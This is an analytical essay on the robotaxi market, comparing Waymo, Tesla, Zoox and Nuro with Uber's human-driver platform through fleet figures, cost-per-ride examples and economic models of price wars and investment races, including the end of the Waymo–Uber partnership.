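Waymo's rise is good evidence that riders' app habits are weak. Nearly all of its early customers in San Francisco must already have known Uber or Lyft, yet they took up a new app with higher fares. Riders who installed an app to try Waymo can install another to try Tesla. In *The Race between Waymo, Cybercab, and Uber*, Pueyo argues that many people already keep several ride-hailing apps and that each robotaxi on the street serves as an advertisement. He disclosed that he bought Tesla stock while writing the article, but his argument applies to every new fleet.

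Riders in Atlanta and Austin had to book Waymo's cars through Uber in February, while Waymo used its own app in its other cities, according to WDEF's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*. Any habit riders formed in those two cities was therefore of using Uber's app rather than Waymo's.

Ghasemi, Drabicki and Kucharski (2023), in *Dynamics of the Ride-Sourcing Market*, simulated two ride-hailing platforms in Amsterdam, with 2,000 travellers and 200 drivers who learned from their own trips, from advertising and from one another. When both platforms started together, they split the market equally. When the second started 25 days late with the same offer, it failed. When it started late but gave riders 80% off for 200 days, it overtook the first platform, but its share fell after the discount ended and then levelled off.

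The late platform failed partly because it could not attract drivers without riders, or riders without drivers. A robotaxi firm needs to attract only riders, and it can put cars on the street before it has any, though it would still have to pay for the cars while they sat empty.

### How far behind the followers are

Many press releases make the followers look closer to catching up than they are by counting test drives or rides with an employee at the wheel. Apart from one planned launch, the table includes only services with nobody in the driver's seat.

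| Firm | Where and since when | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Phoenix since 2020; about 15 US metropolitan areas now | About 4,000 |
| Tesla | Austin and Dallas, with miles counted from January 2026 | 1,507 registered in Texas on 17 November, not all in service |
| Zoox | Parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco; permission to charge since July 2026 | Up to 2,500 a year allowed |
| Nuro, with Lucid and Uber | Bay Area launch planned for late 2026, Houston by mid-2027 | At least 20,000 in the original plan |

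Tesla has moved fast this year. In May it had about 44 robotaxis in Austin, and most of its rides across all cities still had a safety driver, according to Electrek. By 20 August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without safety drivers, as Bonk reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). In Dallas, Model Ys have run around the clock with no one in the driver's seat since 11 November. The Cybercab carries passengers in Austin and Dallas and is due in Miami on 10 December.

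Tesla's Texas registrations overstate how many Cybercabs are in service, because a registered car may not have carried anyone yet. By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in the state, but riders had logged only 518, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). Riders will have missed some, so the number in service is probably between the two.

Tesla is about three and a half years behind Waymo in miles driven without a safety monitor. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla announced its first million on 3 September 2026. Waymo reached that total in January 2023. Between late July and the announcement, Tesla averaged about 14,000 of these miles a day, a distance Waymo's cars covered every hour in California alone.

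On 2 December, Tesla said it had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether these included rides with a supervisor. They probably did, because otherwise Tesla would have had to drive nine million miles in 90 days with a fleet that reached 1,300 cars only at the end. Kothari adds that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles. That comparison overstates Tesla's speed, because Tesla had been developing driver-assistance software for a decade before it offered a robotaxi ride.

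Zoox's progress is harder to judge. It was testing in 12 metropolitan areas by September, but in the newest two, Houston and San Diego, it was only beginning to test, using Toyota Highlanders fitted with sensors, according to Herger's *Zoox Starts Tests in Houston and San Diego* (2026).

The Chinese companies are much closer to Waymo. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and four months later Waymo announced that it had passed 400,000. Pony.ai, which has driverless services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, had 2,768 robotaxis in the third quarter of 2026, more than anyone in the US except Waymo. WeRide began a commercial driverless service in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. At least four companies on two continents have therefore offered paid rides with nobody in the driver's seat, which suggests that other firms can copy Waymo.

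For now, Chinese firms do not threaten Waymo in the US, because the government has banned Chinese driving software from new cars starting with the 2027 model year. That trade barrier may last longer than any advantage Waymo has built, but it doesn't stop Tesla or Zoox, or help Waymo in Europe or the Gulf.

### A market in driving systems

Some developers sell their driving systems to other companies. Nuro supplies the system in Uber's Lucid cars, Wayve works with carmakers, and Nvidia sells computers and software that others can build on. If one of these systems becomes as good as Waymo's, a new robotaxi firm will no longer have to spend $10 billion developing its own.

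In the worked example, a ride at Waymo's current fare brings in $7.36 more than it costs. If a supplier charged $2 a ride for its driverless system, a firm using that system would keep $5.36, or about $39,000 per car per year. The firm would need only enough cars for quick pickups in its first city, rather than the 18,600 busy cars it takes to earn a reasonable return on a $10 billion system.

Renting also makes a price cut, the leader's best way to drive out a rival, less effective. If Waymo lowered its fare to $15, the renter could match it and still make 67 cents a ride. The renter would have little reason to leave the market, and because it had spent almost nothing on research, it would lose little by leaving.

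The supplier still has to recover its development costs, but it can spread them over every fleet that uses its system. If it earned $2 a ride and each car gave 20 rides a day, it would need about 68,500 cars to bring in $1 billion a year. That is far more than any robotaxi firm has today, but Uber, Lyft and a dozen taxi companies might reach it together. The supplier could also sell its system to carmakers for private cars. Every customer's cars would add to the same pool of driving data, which would also weaken the leader's advantage in data.

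The number of good suppliers determines who ends up with the profit. If Nuro alone matched Waymo, it could charge far more than $2, and the lasting advantage would belong to two developers instead of one. If three or four suppliers had equally good systems, each would have already paid for its research and could provide another copy of the software at almost no cost. Each would earn more by cutting its fee than by losing a large customer, so fees would fall towards the cost of support and insurance.

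The market for rented driving systems hardly exists yet. Uber announced its deal with Lucid and Nuro in the summer of 2025 and planned to carry the first riders in late 2026, so even on schedule, getting from a contract to service in one city would take well over a year. A rented system also needs a company to maintain the sensors, assist the car when it needs help and pay after a crash, and Waymo does not have to negotiate any of that with a partner. Waymo could also rent out its own system, giving up some exclusivity before a competitor took it away.

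## Can a network of human drivers hold its ground against a robotaxi fleet?

Human drivers can probably keep the rides at the busiest hours and in the outer suburbs for years, because a platform pays them only for the rides they give. The steady business in city centres will be much harder to keep if robotaxis keep getting cheaper. Uber hopes to keep that business too, by persuading robotaxi owners to sell rides through its app. But Waymo, which has the most robotaxis to offer, withdrew them from Uber in Phoenix in May 2026 and plans to launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028.

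### Khosrowshahi's case for the platform

Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick as Uber's chief executive in 2017 and later gave up its self-driving programme. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi About Aggregation and Autonomy*, from early 2025, he gave several reasons, including a fatal accident and the cost of the programme during the pandemic. Another was that Waymo and other developers did not want to work with a company building a rival system, so Uber had to choose between competing with them and offering their cars on its platform.

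Khosrowshahi accepts that robotaxis will eventually cost less per mile than human drivers. But he expects many developers to get the software working, and he thinks the company that keeps these expensive cars busiest will then be very valuable. Uber already has the riders, and it has drivers who work at rush hour and go home afterwards, so it can use robotaxis for steady demand and human drivers for the peaks.

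His pitch to a robotaxi owner rests on one sum. Uber keeps about 20% of a fare worldwide, which leaves the owner 80%. If Uber can get each car 25% more rides, the owner takes in as much as before:

**0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00**

Khosrowshahi said the early gain in Uber's own markets was much higher than 25%, but gave no figure. He attributed it to shorter gaps between riders, with a car driving two minutes to its next pickup instead of ten.

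This calculation leaves out the cost of providing the extra rides. In the worked example for California, running costs are $2.47 a ride, against an average fare of $19.69. If the cars have to drive more miles to give more rides, the owner breaks even only when rides per car rise by about 30%. If the extra rides come entirely from shorter pickups, a rise of about 25% is enough.

A car that gives 10 rides a day in a new city could easily give 13, but a busy car has less room to improve. To give 25% more rides without driving further, one of Waymo's cars in California would need a passenger aboard for 65% of its miles, up from 52%. Uber's offer is therefore worth most to a firm that is new to a city, and it loses value as the firm's own app fills its cars.

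Khosrowshahi also compared robotaxis to hotels. One company may own a hotel, another may manage it and a third may supply the brand, while a site such as Expedia, which he used to run, brings in guests. He expects the robotaxi business to be split among companies in the same way, with Uber bringing in the riders.

His interviewer asked whether robotaxis might turn out to be more like airlines than hotels. Expedia earned good margins on hotels, many of which were small and independent, but not on flights, because a few large airlines sold most of them. Khosrowshahi replied with his 25% argument and conceded that it assumes several suppliers. In the US, only Waymo and Tesla have more than a thousand robotaxis, so Uber's potential suppliers still look a lot like airlines.

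### Robotaxis at rush hour

A robotaxi costs its owner money all day, whereas a platform pays human drivers nothing between rides. In the worked example, a car's fixed costs are $197 a day, or $8.22 an hour if spread over 24 hours. A car needed only for the four busiest hours has to recover $49.32 in each of those hours to cover the same costs.

The table converts this into a cost per ride, assuming that a car gives two rides an hour whenever there is demand.

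| Hours of demand a day | Rides | Cost per ride, $150,000 car | Cost per ride, $50,000 car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 48 | $6.58 | $4.86 |
| 16 | 32 | $8.63 | $6.06 |
| 10 | 20 | $12.33 | $8.22 |
| 4 | 8 | $27.12 | $16.85 |

No real car can work 24 hours a day, since it has to stop for charging and cleaning.

In the worked example, a human-driven ride of the same length costs about $12.20 if the driver earns $15 an hour after expenses. If drivers want $30 an hour to work at rush hour, the ride costs about $17.50. That is still far less than the robotaxi's $27.12, so human drivers can serve a four-hour peak more cheaply. If drivers earn $15 an hour, a $150,000 robotaxi becomes cheaper only if it is busy for a little over ten hours a day.

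A $50,000 robotaxi needs just under six hours. If drivers want $30 an hour, it needs just under four, and robotaxis become cheaper than human drivers even at rush hour. How long human drivers keep the rush-hour work therefore depends on the price of a robotaxi and how much extra pay it takes to bring drivers out.

The example slightly overstates the robotaxi's cost, because a car that runs four hours a day wears out more slowly. If the $150,000 car lasted eight years instead of four, it would cost about $20.70 a ride at the peak, still more than a human driver.

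Even if human drivers kept the peak hours, their network would still lose most of its business. Suppose a city needs 200 cars for eight hours at night, 500 for twelve hours in the day and 1,000 in the four busiest hours. A firm with $150,000 robotaxis would do best to own 500 of them and leave the rest of the rush-hour demand to human drivers, who would then provide about 17% of all rides. Kalanick's forecast for the Bay Area had people driving 5–10% of the cars.

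Seasonal changes in demand make it even less attractive to own enough cars for every rider. Khosrowshahi told Stratechery that demand in a quiet season can fall to 35% of its peak. A fleet sized for peak demand would then have about two thirds of its cars idle, and the owner would still be paying for them.

Human drivers also have an advantage in places with few riders. A driver who waits at home in a suburb costs Uber nothing, but a robotaxi parked there costs $197 a day. On Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief said business in such places was growing about 1.5 times as fast as in its denser markets worldwide, and he thought Uber had reached only about a fifth of the opportunity. Many suburban riders don't mind waiting, so Uber sells them a cheaper ride that takes longer to arrive.

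All this assumes that there are enough drivers. In *Uber Earnings*, a note for the investment research firm Morningstar, Szumski (2026) reported driver shortages outside the US, caused partly by high fuel prices. If the shortages continue, he thinks Uber may have to bring in robotaxis faster than it would like, on worse terms.

### When a rival's robotaxis can help

Platforms compete for drivers as well as riders, so a platform with no robotaxis can gain when its rival buys some. Siddiq and Taylor show when this happens in *Ride-hailing Platforms*.

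In their model, one platform can buy robotaxis and the other can't afford them. To make it concrete, call the first Uber and the second Lyft. Uber chooses the size of its fleet, then both companies set their fares and their drivers' wages. Uber hires drivers for any rides its robotaxis cannot cover. Riders and drivers respond to both companies' offers:

**riders = m − b × own fare + c × rival's fare**

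**drivers = s × own wage − t × rival's wage**

Once Uber has paid for its robotaxis, it cuts fares to fill them, which takes riders from Lyft. But it also needs fewer drivers and bids less for them, so Lyft can hire drivers for less. Siddiq and Taylor proved that, while Uber still hires some drivers, cheaper robotaxis raise Lyft's profit if and only if a rival's wage matters more to drivers than a rival's fare matters to riders. Once Uber no longer hires any drivers, further falls in the cost of robotaxis can only hurt Lyft.

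To see the size of the effect, let m be 20, let b and s both be 1, and count riders and drivers in thousands. In the middle column below, t is 0.5 and c is 0.2, so drivers switch more readily than riders. In the right-hand column, the two values are swapped.

| Uber's robotaxis | Lyft's profit when drivers switch more readily | Lyft's profit when riders switch more readily |
|---|---|---|
| None | $45,400 | $116,100 |
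| Enough for 2,000 rides | $47,200 | $113,200 |
| Just enough to replace all its drivers | $54,900 | $96,000 |
| As many as it can use, at no cost | $53,200 | $93,200 |

When drivers switch more readily, Lyft's profit peaks at the point where Uber stops hiring. It then falls slightly, but Lyft remains better off than it was before the robotaxis arrived.

This described Uber and Lyft well in 2019, when both relied on drivers and were developing driverless cars. It fits Waymo badly, because Waymo never hired drivers for its rides and so has none to release. Waymo can help Uber in this way only indirectly, by taking riders from Lyft so that Lyft bids less for drivers. Drivers' hourly pay did fall in Los Angeles as Waymo grew, according to Gridwise, but lower pay does little for Uber if it fell because Uber lost riders too.

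The model also leaves out waiting times, so it misses the density effect. When Siddiq and Taylor made demand uncertain, the condition for Lyft to gain stayed the same.

### When robotaxis make rides more expensive

*Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) includes density in its model, so larger networks match cars with riders more efficiently. A fixed fleet of robotaxis and a flexible pool of human drivers serve uncertain demand. Lian and van Ryzin compared fares in four kinds of market with fares in a market that has only human drivers.

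| | One robotaxi supplier | Competing robotaxi suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis and people on one platform | Fares fall | Fares fall further |
| Robotaxis and people on separate platforms | Fares can rise | Lower than with one supplier, but a fall is not guaranteed |

Fares can rise when a single robotaxi supplier runs its own app and human drivers respond strongly to pay. The density effect may explain why. Separate apps split the riders, so human drivers get less work and some quit. The remaining cars are then further apart, which makes each ride more expensive to provide. The robotaxi supplier has no rival robotaxi fleet to undercut it, so it can keep its own fleet small and raise its fares.

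If human drivers in the worked example had a passenger for only 55% of their miles instead of 60%, the cost of a ride would rise from about $12.20 to $13.10. Uber would have to raise its fare by 90 cents to cover this, and Waymo could raise its own by the same amount without becoming less attractive. Riders would then pay more on both apps, even if Waymo's costs had fallen.

California has one large robotaxi supplier, Waymo, which uses its own app. This combination can raise fares, but Waymo probably had little to do with Uber's recent increases there.

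High fares are bad for riders but give Uber some shelter, because its human-driven network would then lose riders slowly instead of collapsing.

### What a price war does to each side

Maryland Smith's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) summarises research by Daehoon Noh, Tunay Tunca and Yi Xu, who compared a platform with a firm that owns its robotaxis and found that the platform often does better. Unless the robotaxi firm has a very large cost advantage, the platform has more revenue potential because it can adjust its supply of cars immediately. It raises the drivers' share of the fare when it needs more drivers and lowers it when it needs fewer, whereas a robotaxi firm has to buy cars.

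They also think a price war hurts the robotaxi firm more than the platform. Both cut fares and earn less, but the platform has no fleet to pay for. Riders may not be better off, because low fares attract so many people that everyone waits longer.

The worked example supports only part of this. If fares fell to $12, a robotaxi giving 20 rides a day would take in $240 and cost $247, so its owner would lose $7 a day. Uber would still collect its 20%, or $2.40 a ride. But the driver would get $9.60 for a ride that costs about $10.10 in car expenses and time. Uber avoids the loss by passing it to drivers, but they can stay home, which leaves Uber with fewer rides to sell.

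A robotaxi owner has less reason to withdraw as long as fares stay above its running costs of $2.47 a ride. Owning the fleet exposes the firm to large losses but also makes it more willing to keep competing, as in Siddiq and Taylor's model. A firm that has to fund itself from its own profits would lose a long price war of this kind, but Waymo can draw on Alphabet's money.

### Cheaper cars, more fleets and riders who prefer them

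The human network's advantages in these models mostly weaken as robotaxis get cheaper. In the favourable case worked out earlier, a robotaxi ride costs 44% as much as a human-driven one. Noh, Tunca and Xu's result does not show that a platform could withstand a gap that large if the driverless firm can also supply enough cars. The rush-hour advantage shrinks too, though demand that lasts only an hour or two a day would still favour human drivers.

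Lian and van Ryzin's warning about high fares is more likely to hold as robotaxis get cheaper, because it depends on whether the robotaxi owner has competitors. A sole supplier could keep the savings as profit.

Competition between fleets would end that shelter, because competing robotaxi suppliers charge less than a single one. This would hurt Uber's drivers but might help Uber, because ten fleets with half-empty cars would have good reason to pay for access to its riders, and Uber could play them off against one another as Expedia does with hotels. Khosrowshahi's plan therefore works best if driverless cars become so easy to get that many of Uber's current drivers lose their jobs.

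He was working towards that future when he praised Nvidia on the 2025 earnings call for offering a design any carmaker can use to build driverless cars. He hopes that in ten years people will be able to put their own cars to work on Uber's app.

A platform has a harder time if riders prefer driverless cars. In Siddiq and Taylor's model, riders choose between platforms and don't care whether a person or a robot picks them up. But riders in the Bay Area paid Waymo $2.22 more than Uber on average, and many of them probably did so because they liked the car. If a driverless ride is worth an extra $2.22, a $150,000 robotaxi needs only about eight busy hours a day, instead of ten, to beat a driver on $15 an hour.

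That preference also makes Uber's mix of human drivers and robotaxis a drawback, because a rider who wants a Waymo is disappointed to get a Toyota with a driver, even if the Toyota comes sooner.

### Waymo's cars on Uber's app

Uber had a chance to prove its case with the country's best robotaxis. In September 2024, Waymo (2024) announced that its cars in Austin and Atlanta would be available only through Uber. The companies divided the work as follows.

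| Uber | Waymo |
|---|---|
| Finds riders and dispatches the cars | Tests and operates the driving system |
| Cleans and repairs the cars | Provides roadside assistance |
| Runs the depots | Handles some rider support |

Uber brought in Moove, a fleet operator it already worked with elsewhere, to run the cars locally. The companies planned to expand the fleet to hundreds of cars over time, but did not disclose in their announcement how they would split the fares.

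According to Uber and Waymo, riders who requested one of four ordinary kinds of Uber, including UberX, might get a Waymo if the trip qualified. They could not order one directly. Waymo told Austin riders that getting one also depended on whether a car was nearby.

On the November 2025 call, Khosrowshahi described the robotaxis' utilization as "very, very high" but gave no number for rides per car. He said Uber was growing more than twice as fast in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta as in the rest of the US, and that drivers' hourly earnings in Austin had outpaced those elsewhere. He added that it was too soon to know whether the robotaxis were the cause.

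There are good reasons to doubt this. Companies tend to launch robotaxis in cities that are already growing, and Uber's growth there may have come from new residents or new offers. The claim about pay also conflicts with Gridwise's earlier study, which found that hourly pay fell in Austin, although the two may cover different periods and groups of drivers. Uber also reported about the same growth in Phoenix, where riders could choose Waymo's own app instead.

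Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)* quotes Khosrowshahi as saying that driverless cars were not profitable and would not be for a few years. Even busy cars can lose money if they cost too much or if two companies have to share the fare.

### The split

Khosrowshahi also compared robotaxi owners to McDonald's, which has its own app but also sells through Uber Eats to keep its restaurants busy. He thought robotaxi owners would do the same. Phoenix is the best test of this comparison because it was the only city where Waymo offered rides through both Uber and its own app.

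Waymo tried that arrangement for almost three years and ended it in May 2026. Popa (2026), in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*, reports that Waymo returned the cars to its own fleet, which also provides public transit trips with Via and deliveries with DoorDash. Those deliveries may fill some of the quiet hours that Uber had offered to fill. Uber said it was preparing to bring another company's driverless cars to Phoenix.

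In July, Waymo told Uber that it would launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. Uber's shares fell more than 4% to below $66, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*. Uber pointed out it would also be free to offer other companies' robotaxis in both cities.

January 2028 is the date Waymo's contract allows, according to IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, so the long notice does not mean that Waymo needs Uber until then. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo plans independent Austin and Atlanta robo-taxi entry in January 2028* says Uber will keep offering Waymo's rides until May 2028, so riders should be able to use either app for about four months. It also says Waymo had discussed leaving its current agreements.

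Waymo and Uber had been arguing about service. IT之家 reports that Waymo criticised Uber's routing and the cleanliness of the cars, while Uber complained about limits on how it could deploy them. When a group of Waymo's cars got lost in Atlanta in May, people familiar with the matter blamed Uber's routing. Uber had also written to Waymo about cars that illegally passed school buses. Because the two companies split the work, each could damage the other's reputation.

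Uber and Waymo were also lobbying against each other. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that human drivers give at least 85% of the rides on any platform with robotaxis during a three-year pilot. Waymo's own app has no human drivers, so the rule would have made Waymo rely on a partner like Uber. Waymo favoured high licence fees for new operators of driverless cars, which it could pay more easily than a start-up could.

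Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, gave a simpler reason for leaving Uber. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), she said Waymo had partnered early on because it lacked scale, and called the result "a little bit of a crapshoot" for riders who wanted a Waymo. She said people who had used Waymo's app in San Francisco expected to use it elsewhere, and Waymo wanted a direct relationship with them. EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026) adds that Uber's appeal had been its large number of riders.

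### What independence costs Waymo

Waymo seems to be giving up Uber's help where it would be most useful, which is outside California, where Waymo's cars make fewer trips. According to Slashdot, Waymo has about 4,000 cars and provides more than 500,000 trips a week, or about 18 per car per day. California accounts for about 357,000 of those trips, and roughly 2,100 of the cars are in San Francisco and Los Angeles. That leaves about 143,000 trips a week for the 1,900 cars elsewhere, or about 11 per car per day.

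This estimate is rough because it combines counts from September and November, and some of those cars may not have been in service yet. It also includes Austin and Atlanta, so it cannot show whether Uber fills the cars better than Waymo does. But it suggests that a typical Waymo outside California could serve many more riders.

By Khosrowshahi's arithmetic, Waymo should accept Uber's offer in a new city. Suppose 200 cars each give 10 rides a day through Waymo's own app, and Uber could raise that to 15 for 20% of the fare. At $19.69 a ride, Waymo would earn about $9,900 more per car each year after running costs, or about $2 million for the whole fleet.

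The calculation reverses once the city matures and Waymo's own app can give each car 20 rides a day. Paying Uber 20% would then cost about $28,700 per car per year, or $5.7 million for the 200 cars and about $575 million for the 20,000 that Waymo wants by the end of 2027. Waymo has to pay for some marketing and customer service of its own, but a firm with rich backers can sensibly give up $2 million a year now to avoid a much larger bill later.

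Waymo could have used Uber for the first few years and left once its cars were busy, as it is doing in Austin and Atlanta. But riders there are used to opening Uber's app, and Waymo will have to win them over again in 2028. Waymo has avoided this problem in most of its new cities, including three this October, by starting without Uber. It knows from San Francisco that its own app can attract riders.

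Waymo still hires companies to look after its cars, and Bloomberg mentions both Uber and Lyft among the firms that have helped it operate. But depot work is easy to outsource. Waymo wants the relationship with riders for itself, and Uber considers that relationship its main strength.

Uber expects to have 700 driverless cars on its platform by the end of 2026, according to Szumski. Waymo already has almost six times as many, and some of Uber's 700 are presumably Waymo's. Szumski thinks that Uber would do best to let partners own the cars, but that Waymo's solo launches make it more likely that Uber will have to finance some itself.

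Waymo could still come to need Uber more than it does now. Its cars in California are driving more miles with no ride assigned, and it plans to have five times as many cars within about a year. If too few people book them through its own app, Waymo would do better to sell some rides through Uber and keep 80% of the fare than to leave cars empty. It would be most likely to do that if Tesla or another rival had begun taking its riders.

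## Are ride-hailing incumbents being drawn into a race for capital they will lose?

Uber is spending heavily on robotaxis, but it is not yet losing a race for capital. About one year of its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and buying equipment, would pay for 120,000 cars. It also seems to borrow more cheaply than Waymo. Lyft has much less to spend, and the start-ups whose driving systems Uber relies on are more vulnerable in a race for capital than either company.

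### How a richer firm can exhaust a poorer one

The economist Lester Telser described the simplest way to lose such a race in *Cutthroat Competition and the Long Purse* (1966). Two firms cut prices until both lose money, and the poorer one runs out first. If each loses $2 billion a year and they start with $20 billion and $6 billion, the fight lasts three years. The survivor has also lost $6 billion, so it gains only if it can later charge enough to earn that back. Telser pointed out that if both firms can foresee who will win, they would do better to agree on a sale at the start.

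Waymo's fleet is too small to exhaust Uber's cash, even though Alphabet has more than 13 times Uber's $17.9 billion in cash and investments. If 20,000 Waymo cars each gave 20 rides a day, and every ride replaced an Uber ride at Uber's average Bay Area fare of $17.47, Uber would lose about $510 million a year, assuming it takes 20% of each fare. That is 5% of its free cash flow. A price war would cost Uber more, because it would also earn less on the rides it kept, but it could limit its fare cuts to the cities where Waymo operates.

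Another weakness in Telser's argument is that a firm with good prospects should be able to borrow enough to outlast a price war. Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein explained why it might not be able to in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (1990). In their model, investors cannot check how much a firm has earned, so they can make it repay them only by threatening to cut off its funding.

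Suppose a start-up needs $10 million a year for two years. A good year brings in $20 million and a bad one $8 million. The chance of a bad year is 30%, so a year brings in $16.4 million on average. After a good year, the start-up could pretend it had a bad one, hand over $8 million and keep the rest. The investors therefore demand $16.4 million after the first year and refuse to fund a second year if they don't get it. The start-up pays if it can, because the extra $8.4 million it hands over by not pretending equals what a second year is worth to it on average. The investors make about $2.5 million on average.

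Their rule also gives a rich rival a way to close the start-up. The rival gains from a price war if:

**rise in the chance of a bad year × extra profit once the start-up closes > cost of the price cuts**

If price cuts raise the chance of a bad first year for the start-up from 30% to 60%, and the rival would earn $15 million more without the start-up, the rival can gain by spending up to $4.5 million on the cuts. It gains because the investors stop funding the start-up after a bad first year. They could halve that gain by promising to fund the second year half the time even after a bad first year. But the threat of losing its funding is also what makes the start-up pay the investors. With a weaker threat, it would pay only $12.2 million after a good year, and the investors would lose about $0.8 million on average.

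This describes Uber poorly, because Uber publishes audited accounts and funds most of its plans from its own cash flow. It fits suppliers such as Nuro much better. According to Vimal (2026), in *Uber reportedly commits $500m to robotaxi startup Nuro*, Uber has put close to $500 million into Nuro, part of it dependent on milestones. If Waymo cut its Bay Area fares just as Nuro's cars arrived, Nuro could miss its targets and lose funding when it most needed it.

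### Buying cars to keep rivals out

Avinash Dixit showed in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) how early spending can keep a rival out of a market. Once a firm has paid for capacity, it will keep using it even at low prices. A potential rival can foresee this and may stay out. A promise to fight would be less convincing, because the firm might prefer to share the market once the rival had entered.

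A fleet deters entrants less if its owner can resell it. In the worked example for California, a $150,000 robotaxi costs $12.33 a ride. Over a year, the owner could avoid half of that, $6.17, by taking the car off the road and cancelling its insurance and depot space. The other half is wear and financing. If nobody would buy the car, the owner would keep running it at any fare above $6.17. If the car could be sold for its full remaining value, the owner would do better to sell it once the fare fell below $12.33. An entrant therefore has to prepare for fares of about $6 if the fleet can't be resold, but only about $12 if it is easy to sell.

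Waymo's cars fall between these cases, because a buyer might want the van but not the sensors. Waymo can also move cars from Phoenix to Denver if Phoenix becomes unprofitable, so its national fleet is a weaker threat to an entrant in any one city than its size suggests.

### When both firms spend too much

Spending can also leave two firms worse off even if neither can drive the other out. Suppose each earns $2 billion a year and a robotaxi programme costs $1 billion a year. If only one firm has a programme, its profit before that cost rises to $4 billion and its rival's profit falls to $0.5 billion. If both have one, they split the market as before, and each earns $1 billion after the cost.

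| Yearly profit | B holds back | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A $2.0 billion, B $2.0 billion | A $0.5 billion, B $3.0 billion |
| **A spends** | A $3.0 billion, B $0.5 billion | A $1.0 billion, B $1.0 billion |

A earns more by spending, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore spend, and each earns $1 billion, although each would earn $2 billion if neither spent.

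The result changes with the cost of the programme.

| Yearly cost of the programme | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Under $1.5 billion | Both spend |
| $1.5–2 billion | One spends and the other concedes |
| Over $2 billion | Neither spends |

A mutually damaging race is less likely when the technology is very expensive, because the second firm does better by giving up. Waymo has already paid for most of its development, so a rival that has not started is more likely than Waymo to give up.

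Spending on robotaxis need not hurt both firms if the service attracts new riders. If each firm spent $1 billion on a programme and its profit before that cost rose to $3.5 billion, it would earn $2.5 billion after the cost, more than it would by holding back.

### An incumbent's choices

A ride-hailing company can respond to robotaxis in several ways, and it can combine them.

| Choice | What it pays for | Main risk |
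|---|---|---|
| Build a driving system | Engineers, computing and test cars | Losing billions that it cannot recover |
| Buy stakes in developers | Shares | The developer fails or sells its rides elsewhere |
| Finance cars | Vehicles, chargers and depots | The cars stand idle or lose their value |
| Sell rides for robotaxi owners | Little beyond its existing app | The owners leave, as Waymo did in Phoenix |
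| Wait | Nothing yet | The best partners are no longer available |

Uber has tried everything except waiting.

### Uber's own driving system

Uber began its driverless-car work in February 2015 through a research partnership with Carnegie Mellon University that became its Advanced Technologies Group. By May 2016 it was showing a prototype based on a Ford Fusion. That summer it bought Otto and brought in its founder, Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's driverless cars. Waymo sued Uber, accusing Levandowski of stealing trade secrets, and the companies settled in 2018. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

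Harrison puts the cost at $2.5 billion over five years. He quotes an assessment from September 2020 that the group's car couldn't drive more than half a mile "without encountering a problem". That December, Uber transferred the group to Aurora, another developer of driving systems.

Harrison calls this a $4 billion sale, but Uber received shares in Aurora and no cash. It also invested $400 million in Aurora, and ended up with about a quarter of the combined company. The deal valued Uber's self-driving group at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion in 2019, when Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $1 billion in the group.

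Kalanick said in March 2025 that Uber had been behind only Waymo and would have passed it "in short order". The half-mile assessment makes that hard to believe. Money was an even bigger problem. Uber had spent about $500 million a year on the project, while Waymo raised $3.2 billion in 2020 alone and kept raising. Uber's free cash flow was negative by more than $3 billion that year, as the pandemic kept riders at home. Uber lost a race for capital in 2020, before robotaxis had taken a noticeable number of its riders.

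Uber has since invested $100 million in Atoms, the company of its former chief executive, Kalanick (Popa, 2026, *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski*). The Financial Times reports that Atoms is developing robotaxi technology under Levandowski, but Atoms denies that it is entering the market.

### The $10 billion pledge

In August 2026, Uber said in its *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that it expected to commit more than $10 billion to driverless vehicles "over the coming years". The money covers infrastructure, stakes in other companies and commitments to buy vehicles. Balaji Krishnamurthy, Uber's chief financial officer, said on the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had already announced most of these investments with its partners.

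Krishnamurthy said that Uber's partners had raised $2.50 from other investors for every dollar Uber put in. If Uber's stake persuaded them to join, each dollar from Uber brought its partners much more than a dollar in funding. But some of those investors might have invested anyway.

| Uber's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Free cash flow, year to June 2026 | $10.1 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments, end of June | $5.4 billion |
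| Stakes in other companies, end of June | $12.5 billion |
| Pledge for driverless vehicles | More than $10 billion over several years |
| Takeover of Delivery Hero, a food-delivery company | $14.8 billion |
| Purchases of its own shares, first half of 2026 | About $3.5 billion |

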